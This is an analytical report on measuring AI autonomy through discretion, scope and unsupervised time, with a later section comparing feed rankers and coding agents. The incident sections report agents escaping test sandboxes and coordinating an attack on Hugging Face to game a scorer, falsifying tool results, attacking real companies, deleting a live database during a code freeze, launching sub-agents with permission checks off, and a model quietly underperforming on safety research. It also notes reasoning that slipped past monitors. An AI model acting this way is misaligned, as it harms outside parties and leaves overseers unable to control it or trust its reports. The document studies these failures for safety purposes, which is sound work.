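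Discretion has the advantage of coming first in the chain of causes. A system that never departed from what people wanted would not commit sabotage or escape, however wide its reach or long its running time. Discretion is also the only one of the three measures that tracks a gradual handover. However, the number of choices left open to a system matters less than how well it makes them, which depends on its propensities and competence. Reducing discretion can even increase the risk. Software that must pay every invoice from an approved supplier will pay a thief who has taken over the supplier's email account, whereas a clerk with some freedom might phone the supplier first.

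The case for measuring scope is more practical. Operators can limit scope in advance without knowing a system's goals or relying on someone to watch it, and they can test the limit by trying to reach the live database from the agent's account. The case is weaker where the work requires wide access, as AI research does, and where operators don't know everything their credentials give access to. Even so, scope is probably the best single measure unless the system tries to get around its limits, in which case a list of what it can reach may soon be out of date.

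## What do recent incidents and experiments show about the three measures?

Incidents from 2025 and 2026 support measuring scope, as long as the measurement covers what a system can actually reach and not only what its operators intended. Actual and intended reach differed in every case in the table below. Experiments from the same period also suggest that models differ in their willingness to cause harm, which discretion, scope and unsupervised time don't measure. In one simulated test, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action more than twice as often as two newer models with the same permissions.

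| Case | Left to the agents | Intended reach | Actual reach | Time unwatched | Best warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hacking test, July 2026 | How to attack a program through one specified weakness | A sealed container and a store of software packages | One another, the internet, Hugging Face, OpenAI's research systems | 12 days from the first messages to the discovery | Scope |
| Four Anthropic test incidents | How to break into a fictional target | A simulated network | The internet | Up to about seven months | Scope |
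| Anthropic's internal agents, disclosed August 2026 | How to do an open-ended task | A sensitive computing cluster, with permission checks | The same cluster, without the checks | Until someone missed the deleted jobs | Unsupervised time |
| Replit's coding agent, July 2025 | Nothing, during a code freeze | No changes to any data | A customer's live database | Long enough for one deletion | Scope |

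### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, according to an investigation for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

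The agents' instructions limited their discretion by allowing them to use only the specified weakness, and the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. OpenAI has not published the exact prompt, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. But an estimated 30% to 40% of the test's targets are impossible to break into in the permitted way, so many agents had a task with no legitimate solution.

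These agents looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they could produce the correct answer to any task, but they expected the scoring program to also check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI describes an attempt to steal solutions. OpenAI had apparently never implemented this check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

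A list of what the agents could reach would have given partial warning. They all installed software through one shared internal service that did not keep its users' activity separate, so an assessor could have worked out that the agents weren't isolated from one another. Their route to the internet was harder to foresee because it relied on previously unknown flaws in the service.

OpenAI also had several chances to intervene. In May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring alert led staff to similar activity in an earlier ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that they didn't need to stop it. On July 5, after the shared service failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses it found and resumed testing on July 7. The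 main attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

Unsupervised time is therefore hard to measure here. It ended by June 27 if staff only needed enough information to stop the agents, but it lasted another 23 days if someone had to understand what the agents were doing. Like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, OpenAI's staff had time to act but misread the situation. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the messages.

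None of the three measures counts how many agents work together. One agent assigned tasks to hundreds of others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Wijk and colleagues think even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved some of the group's results alone. Joining the group also affected behaviour, which an assessor who rated each agent separately would have missed. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part.

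The investigation has weaknesses. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, and the investigators had six days on site. They also had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack.

### Four tests with a live internet connection

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four smaller incidents, which involved seven test runs with 10 to 34 hours of active work each. In each run, the model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional organisation's computers. Anthropic set this goal but, as it had explained in July, prescribed no method. The prompts did not specify which systems were off limits. They also told the models that they had no internet access, which was untrue because someone had misconfigured the test environment.

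- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real.
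- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried and failed to abandon its task.

In the January run, Opus 4.6 worked for at most 34 hours, but Anthropic didn't discover the break-in until August, about seven months later. A threshold based on running time would not have distinguished this run from any other long test.

Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A basic check of actual scope takes little effort, since someone only has to try to reach an outside website from inside the environment before the test begins. That might not have been enough in the Mythos 5 case, because the model reached the internet with credentials it found during the task. The tester would also have had to try every credential in the environment. A tester at PocketOS would have had to do the same, because the agent's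 dangerous access came from a token in an unrelated file.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute had a different problem, because the institute deliberately gave its agents a wide scope by allowing them internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute ran one challenge 122 times in late July, and in ten runs an agent acted against real targets, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's commentary. A correct list of what the agents could reach would have included the whole internet from the start.

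### Written limits and technical limits

The Replit agent had the least discretion of any agent in the table, since the code freeze allowed it no changes, but it still had working access to the live database. Replit later separated its test and live databases, which was therefore a better safeguard than another written order.

Anthropic has since measured how quickly a written limit can lose its effect. Its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident, starting near the model's harmful actions, inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and counted how often the model stopped.

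| Position of the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the model's next action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The model had already begun misbehaving at these points, so a reminder at the start of a new task might work better. But three turns is a tiny part of a run in which Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions. If an operator had to repeat the rule before every action to keep it effective, they would be supervising the agent almost continuously. A firewall that blocks the connection stays equally effective throughout the run.

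Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 stronger evidence that its targets were real. The model was then more likely to acknowledge that possibility, but its behaviour did not change significantly. Only telling it directly that it was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the software by its original route. Opus 4.7 was more responsive, attacking much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attacks. The same written limit can restrict one model's discretion much more than another's.

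### Unmonitored agents inside Anthropic

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* discloses an incident in the company's own research systems. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this because it had no monitoring records for the agents.

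All three measures were high here, but unsupervised time was the clearest warning sign. Anthropic didn't log the employee's AI use, so even frequent reviews of records could not have found the problem. Staff noticed only because the missing jobs were conspicuous. If the agent had copied files instead, they might never have noticed. Anthropic has added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping their permission checks. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's admission that monitoring after the fact "still doesn't cover all employees" or all use of its sensitive clusters.

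Partial monitoring is better at catching long campaigns than brief mistakes. One of Anthropic's automated monitors examined 0.2% of a broad category of internal traffic. If it sampled requests independently, misconduct spread over 1,000 requests would have about an 86% chance of appearing in the sample at least once, compared with 2% for misconduct confined to ten requests. The monitor would therefore barely reduce unsupervised time in the shorter episode.

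The monitor must also recognise harmful behaviour. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly reasoned that its environment was simulated, which led the monitors to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

### The same permissions, different behaviour

Discretion, scope and unsupervised time describe a system's opportunities to cause harm. Propensity is how often it takes them. Researchers can estimate propensity by giving several models the same tasks and permissions and counting how often each breaks the rules.

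After its incidents, Anthropic ran tests that recreated parts of them. In one test, the only solution was outside the stated scope. In others, a model could finish the task only by probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment it ran in. Of the models tested, Mythos 5 was the most prone to leave its sandbox or act against outsiders.

Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time in a simulated replica of its own incident. The rate was roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautions that uncertainty about the set-up makes it hard to know how worrying the lower rate is.

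None of the three measures can explain this difference, because the models had the same opportunities. In the illustrative formula for irreversible mistakes, the difference has the same effect as extending the time before review from 30 to 80 minutes. A framework that put Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 in the same class would not capture it.

The developer's name isn't a good guide either, since Anthropic made all three models. Capability may also be a poor guide. The internal research model was roughly as capable as Mythos 5, but it stopped its attack once it realised that its targets were real. That may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most of Anthropic's replays.

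Propensity also depends on how people set a model up. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI created a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and standing instructions. A different scaffold may also change what the model can do, so this is not a strict comparison at fixed permissions. But it suggests that a propensity score for a model alone could be badly wrong for a particular product.

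Observed behaviour has already influenced Anthropic's view of its risks. The company cited the cybersecurity incidents when it raised its misalignment rating in August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But it acknowledged that its formal arguments probably still supported the lower rating.

A better-behaved model isn't necessarily less risky, because companies may trust it with more. Anthropic writes in *How we contain Claude across products* that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access is now routine. It says that failures have become less likely while the damage they could do has grown, so a framework that tracked only propensity would show steady improvement and miss the growing scope.

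### Weaker work on safety research

A system can behave harmfully without exceeding its permissions. In a controlled safety experiment, Anthropic asked Claude to find new kinds of training data that make models misbehave. Claude improved existing methods but avoided inventing new ones, and didn't say it was refusing part of the task. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic discovered this three days later, when someone read the experiment's notebook. He considers Claude's reluctance understandable but thinks it should have refused openly.

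Researchers who don't know that a model is holding back may wrongly conclude that a safety method doesn't work.

Reviewing the output may not be enough to catch a model that holds back in safety research. If the model completed 16% of graded items in ordinary research but only 10% in safety research, a reviewer would need roughly 500 graded items of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even if a person read every result within an hour, the unsupervised time for this problem could be months.

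Propensity is therefore more than one quantity. A model that never leaves its sandbox might still put less effort into work it objects to, so a company that chose a model by its sandbox record alone would learn little about whether to trust it with safety work.

### How far the evidence goes

Most incident reports don't include the number of similar runs that ended without harm. By July, Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The fourth incident was in transcripts that Anthropic had missed in that review. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, about one run in 12 involved action against real targets, roughly 2,000 times the rate in Anthropic's review.

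The two rates are not comparable because the institute repeated a single challenge with the internet deliberately connected, while Anthropic's figure combines many kinds of test. According to a letter published by the office of US congressman Greg Casar, Anthropic has not fully explained which models, dates and tests the 141,006 runs cover. The institute's published totals are also incomplete. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two, but the totals don't include the number of runs for each model, so readers cannot tell which was more likely to misbehave.

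Public incidents are also a selective sample, because companies and journalists report the ones they notice. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies and wants developers to log them systematically. Consistent logs would at least let researchers compare the number of incidents with the amount of use.

The hacking tests differ from ordinary use too. The developers had told the models to break into systems and had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent it. Anthropic found that the safeguards in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two of the three incidents it studied in depth. A day-long hacking exercise is also unlike typical Claude Code use, in which most turns last under a minute. But AI companies' internal work can be closer to the tests, as with the unmonitored agents on Anthropic's cluster.

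Agents can cheat without humans losing control of them. Hugging Face cut off the agents on July 13, and OpenAI stopped the evaluations once it understood what was happening. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, places three of the incidents at Level 2 of its scale for loss-of-control risk. Most of the agents were trying to get a passing score, and the investigators found that agents that discussed altering their own records were always trying to fool the scoring program, not people.

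Still, some of the methods would be useful to a system with worse aims. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified tool results. The falsifications they found were small, obvious trials, but people would rely on transcripts like these to discover a more serious problem.

All the propensity figures are less certain because the models suspect they are being tested. If a model behaves better because it suspects a test, the test will understate its rate of misbehavior in real use. Anthropic argues in its August risk report that such suspicion only partly undermines its assessments, while Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine them considerably.

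The bias can also run the other way. In Anthropic's replica, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might have held back if they had judged the targets to be real. Mythos 5 reasoned the same way during its original test, although other copies of the model, shown the evidence one piece at a time, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. A model that takes harmful actions in simulations is dangerous in real use if it mistakes real systems for simulated ones.

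## Can a recommender and an AI agent share one scale?

A recommender and an AI agent can both be measured by discretion, scope and unsupervised time, but a single score would hide the main difference between them. An agent changes files, accounts or machines directly, while a recommender's suggestions have no effect until people respond to them. The difference shrinks when people follow suggestions without checking them, or when the recommender's training rewards it for changing people.

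### A feed ranker and a coding agent

Compare a social media feed ranker, which sorts posts for each user, with a coding agent that repairs a company's live software.

| | Feed ranker | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion | The order of posts, toward a goal the company set, such as clicks | Which files to change and which commands to run |
| Scope | Directly, only a screen. Through the screen, everyone who uses the platform | Whatever its credentials give access to |
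| Unsupervised time | Nobody reviews single rankings, and a gradual effect on users may go unnoticed for years | Until someone reads the changes or something breaks |
| Typical harm | A small change in many people | A large change to one organisation's data |

A ranker ordering ten posts has more than 3.6 million possible orders to choose from, while an agent deciding whether to delete a database has two options. Counting options is therefore a poor way to compare their discretion. How much the outcomes differ matters more, and for a ranker that difference depends on its readers.

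A recommender's unsupervised time is also hard to state. Engineers who watch total clicks would notice a broken ranker within minutes, but clicks wouldn't reveal a slow change in users' opinions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues measured such a change in the summer of 2023, in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, but *Nature* published the results in February 2026, when the ranker may have been quite different. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) cites news reports from late 2025 that X was moving to a ranking model based on Grok, the language model behind its chatbot.

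### What a ranker can gain by changing its users

The best argument for a shared scale is that a ranker, like an agent, can improve its results by changing the world. Suppose a ranker can show users a calm post or an angry one. The calm post earns 5 clicks per 100 views today and leaves tomorrow's rate at 5. The angry post earns only 4 today, but it draws people into the argument, so they click 8 times per 100 views tomorrow. A ranker trained on today's clicks shows the calm post, but one trained on both days' clicks shows the angry post, because 4 + 8 is more than 5 + 5. The second ranker gets more clicks by making users angrier, even though nobody at the company asked for that.

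*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studied this incentive in a simulation. The researchers compared three rankers: one trained on long-run engagement, one trained only on the next click, and one penalised for shifting users' preferences. Their baseline was how preferences would drift if users saw random recommendations. On their measure, the long-run ranker did 35% worse than the next-click ranker, which did 40% worse than the penalised one. Training only on immediate clicks therefore reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

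A recommender with a short-term objective can also acquire a long-run incentive by accident. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), each simulated news recommender was trained only to predict the next click. But the researchers trained 20 copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. Copies that had made their readers more predictable scored higher, so they were more likely to be kept. This selection made the recommenders more accurate and made readers' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't exploit the incentive.

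Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating the copies among different groups of readers, so that no copy would benefit from its own past influence. This worked in two very simple test problems but not in the news simulation.

The simulations establish that a company can create the incentive without intending to, but neither study shows that real platforms manipulate their users. Krueger and colleagues designed their simulated readers so that articles would change the readers' interests, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had measured how much harmful influence occurs in practice. A coding agent scored on how many software tests pass has a similar incentive. It can raise its score by weakening the tests instead of repairing the program, much as a ranker scored on predictions can make people easier to predict instead of predicting them better.

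### Testing whether a ranker is an agent

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit qualifies, because it would choose another price if customers cared more about cost. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

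Here is the test applied to the rankers that choose between calm and angry posts:

1. List what to measure: the post shown, the user's interest afterwards and the clicks.
2. Change one effect. For example, suppose angry posts no longer increase tomorrow's interest, so either post leads to 5 clicks tomorrow.
3. Retrain each ranker under the new conditions and see whether its choice changes. The two-day ranker switches to the calm post, because 4 + 5 is less than 5 + 5. The one-day ranker was already showing the calm post and carries on.
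4. Disconnect the ranker by showing users a random post whatever it picks, then repeat the change. A ranker that had adapted in order to win clicks now has no reason to respond.
5. Reconnect the ranker, but make clicks independent of users' interest. If the ranker stops responding to changes in interest, then interest was only a means of getting clicks.

Both rankers count as agents with respect to today's clicks, since each would show a different kind of post if the current kind stopped getting clicks. Only the two-day ranker also adapts to how posts change people. Kenton and colleagues treat this kind of adaptation as the sign that an influence is goal-directed rather than a side effect.

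The answer depends on what counts as part of the system. A ranker with frozen settings doesn't adapt, so it generally isn't an agent by itself, but the ranker and its retraining process together are one, just as a thermostat becomes part of an agent once its designers are included. A coding agent based on a language model can often adapt without retraining. If its user mentions that the "clean up" command now deletes live data, it can avoid the command within seconds. The ranker might need a night of retraining to make a comparable change.

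The test can also expose a safeguard that doesn't work. Some researchers had proposed rewarding a ranker for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that the ranker would gain nothing by changing those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this doesn't work if the company builds the model from past clicks, because its predictions then already reflect how people changed after seeing earlier recommendations, and the ranker can still adapt to those changes.

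The test has two drawbacks as a basis for a scale. Its result depends on which variables the assessor includes. If the assessor measured users' interest but left out clicks, interest would look like the ranker's goal. The test also gives a yes or no answer, not a level. Kenton and colleagues' simplest agent, a mouse looking for cheese in a row of three squares, gets the same result as a system that could influence an election.

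### What experiments on real feeds have found

Field experiments can show whether the order of posts affects people at all. Besides Gauthier and colleagues, two teams have recently run large ones. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reported theirs in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in revised form in 2025. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) reported theirs in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. All three experiments studied users in the United States.

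| Experiment | People and length | Change to the feed | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 people, about 7 weeks in 2023 | X's ranker switched on or off | On: opinions on policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Off: no significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 people, 10 days in 2024 | Fewer or more hostile political posts on X | Fewer: 2.1 degrees warmer toward the opposing party. More: 2.5 degrees colder |
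| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 people, 6 months in 2024–25 | Five alternative rankers on X, Facebook and Reddit | Hostility between parties about 0.03 standard deviations lower |

The degrees come from a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party or its supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned people to X's ranked feed or to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from accounts they follow. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed raised the share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable from about 20% to 25%. The switch had no detectable effect on which party they supported or how they felt about the other party. The ranked feed showed posts from political activists 27% more often than the chronological feed and posts from news organisations 58% less often.

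Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the feed as it loaded. A language model identified political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour, and the extension moved them down. "We didn't remove anything," Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University. This experiment is the cleanest evidence that order alone matters, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. The opposite experiment inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds, so it did not test order alone. About 74% of participants in the two experiments noticed no effect on their experience of X.

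Stray and colleagues found a smaller effect over a longer period. Their rankers narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and the effect was probably weaker because participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones. Time on X rose by about 19 seconds a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell by 22 and 12 seconds. A platform can therefore make its feed less divisive without losing much of its users' time.

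These effects are small for any one person, but if the 5.5-point change in views of the Trump investigations held for a million similar users, 55,000 more people would hold that opinion. The experiments don't show whether X's ranker promotes divisive posts because they change people or simply because people already click on them. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found 39% more toxic content in X's "For You" feed than in its "Following" feed, with an increase of 80% for left-leaning users and no significant change for right-leaning ones. This finding also describes only what the ranker selects. Only a test like Kenton and colleagues' could show whether the ranker adapts to how users change.

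### Do people still make the decision?

The usual argument against a shared scale is that a recommender leaves the action to people, who can ignore its suggestions. The protection this offers depends on how often they reject bad ones.

Research on automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's advice, suggests they often don't. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

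| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists gave a wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The AI was simulated and wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary work. Other research has found similar effects. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without any advice. The paper also reports that people defer more when advice is hard to verify, and that explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight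 Language Models in Dermatology* cites a randomised study in which systematically biased predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3%.

People don't always defer to a recommender. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although the model did well by itself. The doctors apparently failed to use good advice. A person in the loop can therefore be a real check, a formality or an obstacle, and an assessor has to measure which role the person plays.

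Suppose a system makes ten mistakes in every 1,000 recommendations. If it acted alone, all ten would take effect. If people accept 80% of its recommendations, eight mistakes take effect, so the recommender is nearly as dangerous as an agent with the same reach. If they accept only 10%, one mistake takes effect, and the recommender is much safer than the agent.

Social media feeds add a further difficulty because users see only the posts the ranker put near the top. They can scroll past those posts but can't object to the omission of others they never saw, whereas a radiologist can look at the mammogram and disagree.

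### Software that recommends targets

The claim that people still take the action when software only recommends it is hardest to defend in military targeting, where the action is lethal and often urgent. Directive 3000.09 is usually read as not covering software that only recommends targets. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known programme of this kind, began by using AI to find objects of interest in drone video.

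At a hearing in Washington on September 16, 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If software proposes 60 targets an hour to one officer, the officer has a minute for each. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 also had about a minute, and they accepted the software's label because they had no second source of information.

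Evidence about the results is limited. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a journalist's investigation of early military AI in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the AI had reduced civilian harm. The Intercept published a partner report, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). A rise in deaths after the software arrived doesn't prove that the software caused it, because the number of strikes and the rules for approving them can change at the same time. But it is a reason not to assume that human approval makes such software safe.

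Advice and action are also becoming harder to tell apart. Scale AI uses the phrase "agentic warfare" for AI agents that combine incoming data and propose courses of action to commanders. Tan notes in Just Security that it is unclear where this would fall under the Pentagon's definitions. An agent might choose which sensors to consult, discard most of the possible plans and present two, so that it has made most of the decisions before a commander makes the final one by approving a plan.

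### Different harms, and stopping a ranker

A second argument against a shared scale is that the harms show up in different ways. When an agent deletes a database, the harm has an identifiable victim and time, and usually a log entry. A ranker's harm may be visible only in a comparison of large groups. In the X experiment, about 20 in every 100 people would have considered the Trump investigations unacceptable on the chronological feed, and the ranked feed added about five more, but nobody could identify which five. Incident reports can therefore reveal a lot about agents but would miss most of what a ranker does. The X experiment could measure a ranker's effect by randomising people over seven weeks, but that method is poorly suited to finding a deleted database.

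This is a good reason to collect different evidence for each system, but it doesn't settle whether both can have large effects without supervision.

The third argument is that a ranker is easy to stop. It doesn't hold passwords or copy itself to other servers, and a platform can replace it with a chronological feed. But stopping a ranker may not undo its effects. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, when people who had been using X's ranked feed switched to the chronological one, their political opinions didn't change significantly over seven weeks.

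The likely reason is that the ranker had already influenced whom they followed. A user who turns the ranker off still follows the accounts they added while it was on. People the experiment moved to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

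Another possible explanation is that the people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment differed from everyone else in ways the researchers didn't measure, such as being easier to influence. Reweighting the two groups to match on age, education and similar traits didn't remove the difference, but it couldn't rule out differences in personality.

Agents are often easy to stop too. Anyone at PocketOS could have closed the coding agent's session, but by then it had deleted the data. The company recovered because its cloud host could restore the database. A platform has no similar backup from which to restore its users' earlier opinions.

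### Tool AI and oracle AI

Researchers compared AI that advises with AI that acts long before language models could do much of either. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined "oracle AI", a system that affects the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. A very capable oracle could use its answers to manipulate the people who read them, and people might carry out a plan it gave them without understanding the consequences.

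Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was more optimistic about what he called "tool AI" in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but doesn't try to make anyone drive it. A user who dislikes the route can ignore it or ask for another. Karnofsky thought much more powerful systems could work the same way, by calculating which action would best serve a goal and showing people the answer and the reasoning behind it.

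Gwern Branwen replied to this idea with two arguments in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). The economic argument is that a tool has to wait for a person, so a competitor that lets its system act will be faster and cheaper. The second argument is that a system will learn more if it can choose what data to collect, what to compute and which experiments to run than if it passively receives data, so agents will also become better at giving answers.

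Events have mostly supported the economic argument. Companies sold language models first as chatbots and then as agents, and experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users. Recommenders have moved in the same direction without gaining new permissions. Carroll and colleagues describe growing interest in training recommenders on long-run engagement, with notable work at YouTube and Meta. This training rewards recommenders for the later effects of what they show.

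Karnofsky's argument is still strong where people can easily check the advice, as when a driver can see that a route leads into a lake. The argument is weaker for a recommendation feed, whose user can't see the alternatives, and for a target list that arrives faster than anyone can examine it. Safety in these cases depends more on whether people have the time and information to reject the system's output than on whether the system is called a tool.

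### Rating the deployed system

Whether a language model is a tool or an agent depends on what someone decides to do with its output. Suppose a user asks how to free up space on a server, and the model replies with a command that deletes old backups. In a chat window, the user can read the command and notice that one of the backups is still needed. If the same model runs in a scaffold that executes its commands, the same text deletes that backup before anyone reads it.

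Recommenders can also cross this line. When a video site suggests a next video, the viewer chooses whether to watch it. If the site turns on autoplay, the video starts unless the viewer cancels within a few seconds. The ranking software is unchanged, but the site has moved from level 4 of Sheridan and Verplank's ladder, where a computer suggests one option, to level 6, where it acts unless a person vetoes.

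A level therefore has to apply to the deployed system, including its scaffold, its permissions and the people who check it. For a ranker, that includes the retraining process too. Two rankers might produce identical feeds today, but if the company freezes one and retrains the other every night on long-run clicks, only the second can adapt to how the posts it shows change people.

Military systems raise the same issue on a larger scale. Tan suggests that autonomy may come to lie less in individual weapons than in a network of connected platforms. A missile that hits only the target an operator selected would then look semi-autonomous, even if software elsewhere in the network had found the target, ranked it first and recommended the strike.

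A drawback of rating deployed systems is that one model may run in thousands of products, and its developer can't inspect them all, especially if anyone can download the model. Capability tests of the model are still useful because they indicate what it might do in the most permissive scaffold, but they can't show whether a particular product gives advice or takes actions.

### The same measures without a total

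A middle position is to describe recommenders and agents with the same three measures but never combine them into one score. With a combined score, the order of two systems can depend on how the measures are weighted. Using the same measures for both also keeps feed rankers within the framework. The AI Agent Index, by contrast, accepted only systems that could write to a computer, so a feed ranker would not have qualified however many people it reached.

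The measures need some adjustment to fit both recommenders and agents. Scope should have two entries for a recommender, one for what it can change directly and one for what it can change through people. The second is only meaningful with an estimate of how often people follow the advice. If doctors accept 95% of a system's suggested drug doses, its reach is close to that of an agent that orders the drugs itself, but its reach is much smaller if they accept 20% and check the rest.

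Acceptance rates work well for systems that suggest drug doses or military targets, because each suggestion leads to a decision that someone can count. Users don't accept or reject a feed's effect on their political opinions, so an assessor would need experiments like those on X to measure it.

With separate measures, a regulator can't say whether a feed ranker or a coding agent is more autonomous, but it rarely needs to know. It can require platforms to let outside researchers run experiments on their feeds, or require backups before an agent can access a live database, without comparing the two kinds of system.

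More seriously, the three measures leave out what the company trains the system to achieve. The ranker trained on today's clicks and the one trained on two days' clicks choose among the same posts, reach the same users and run for the same time without review. Their profiles would be identical, although training rewards only one of them for making people angrier. A recommender's profile should therefore also state which results its training rewards and how far into the future those results extend.
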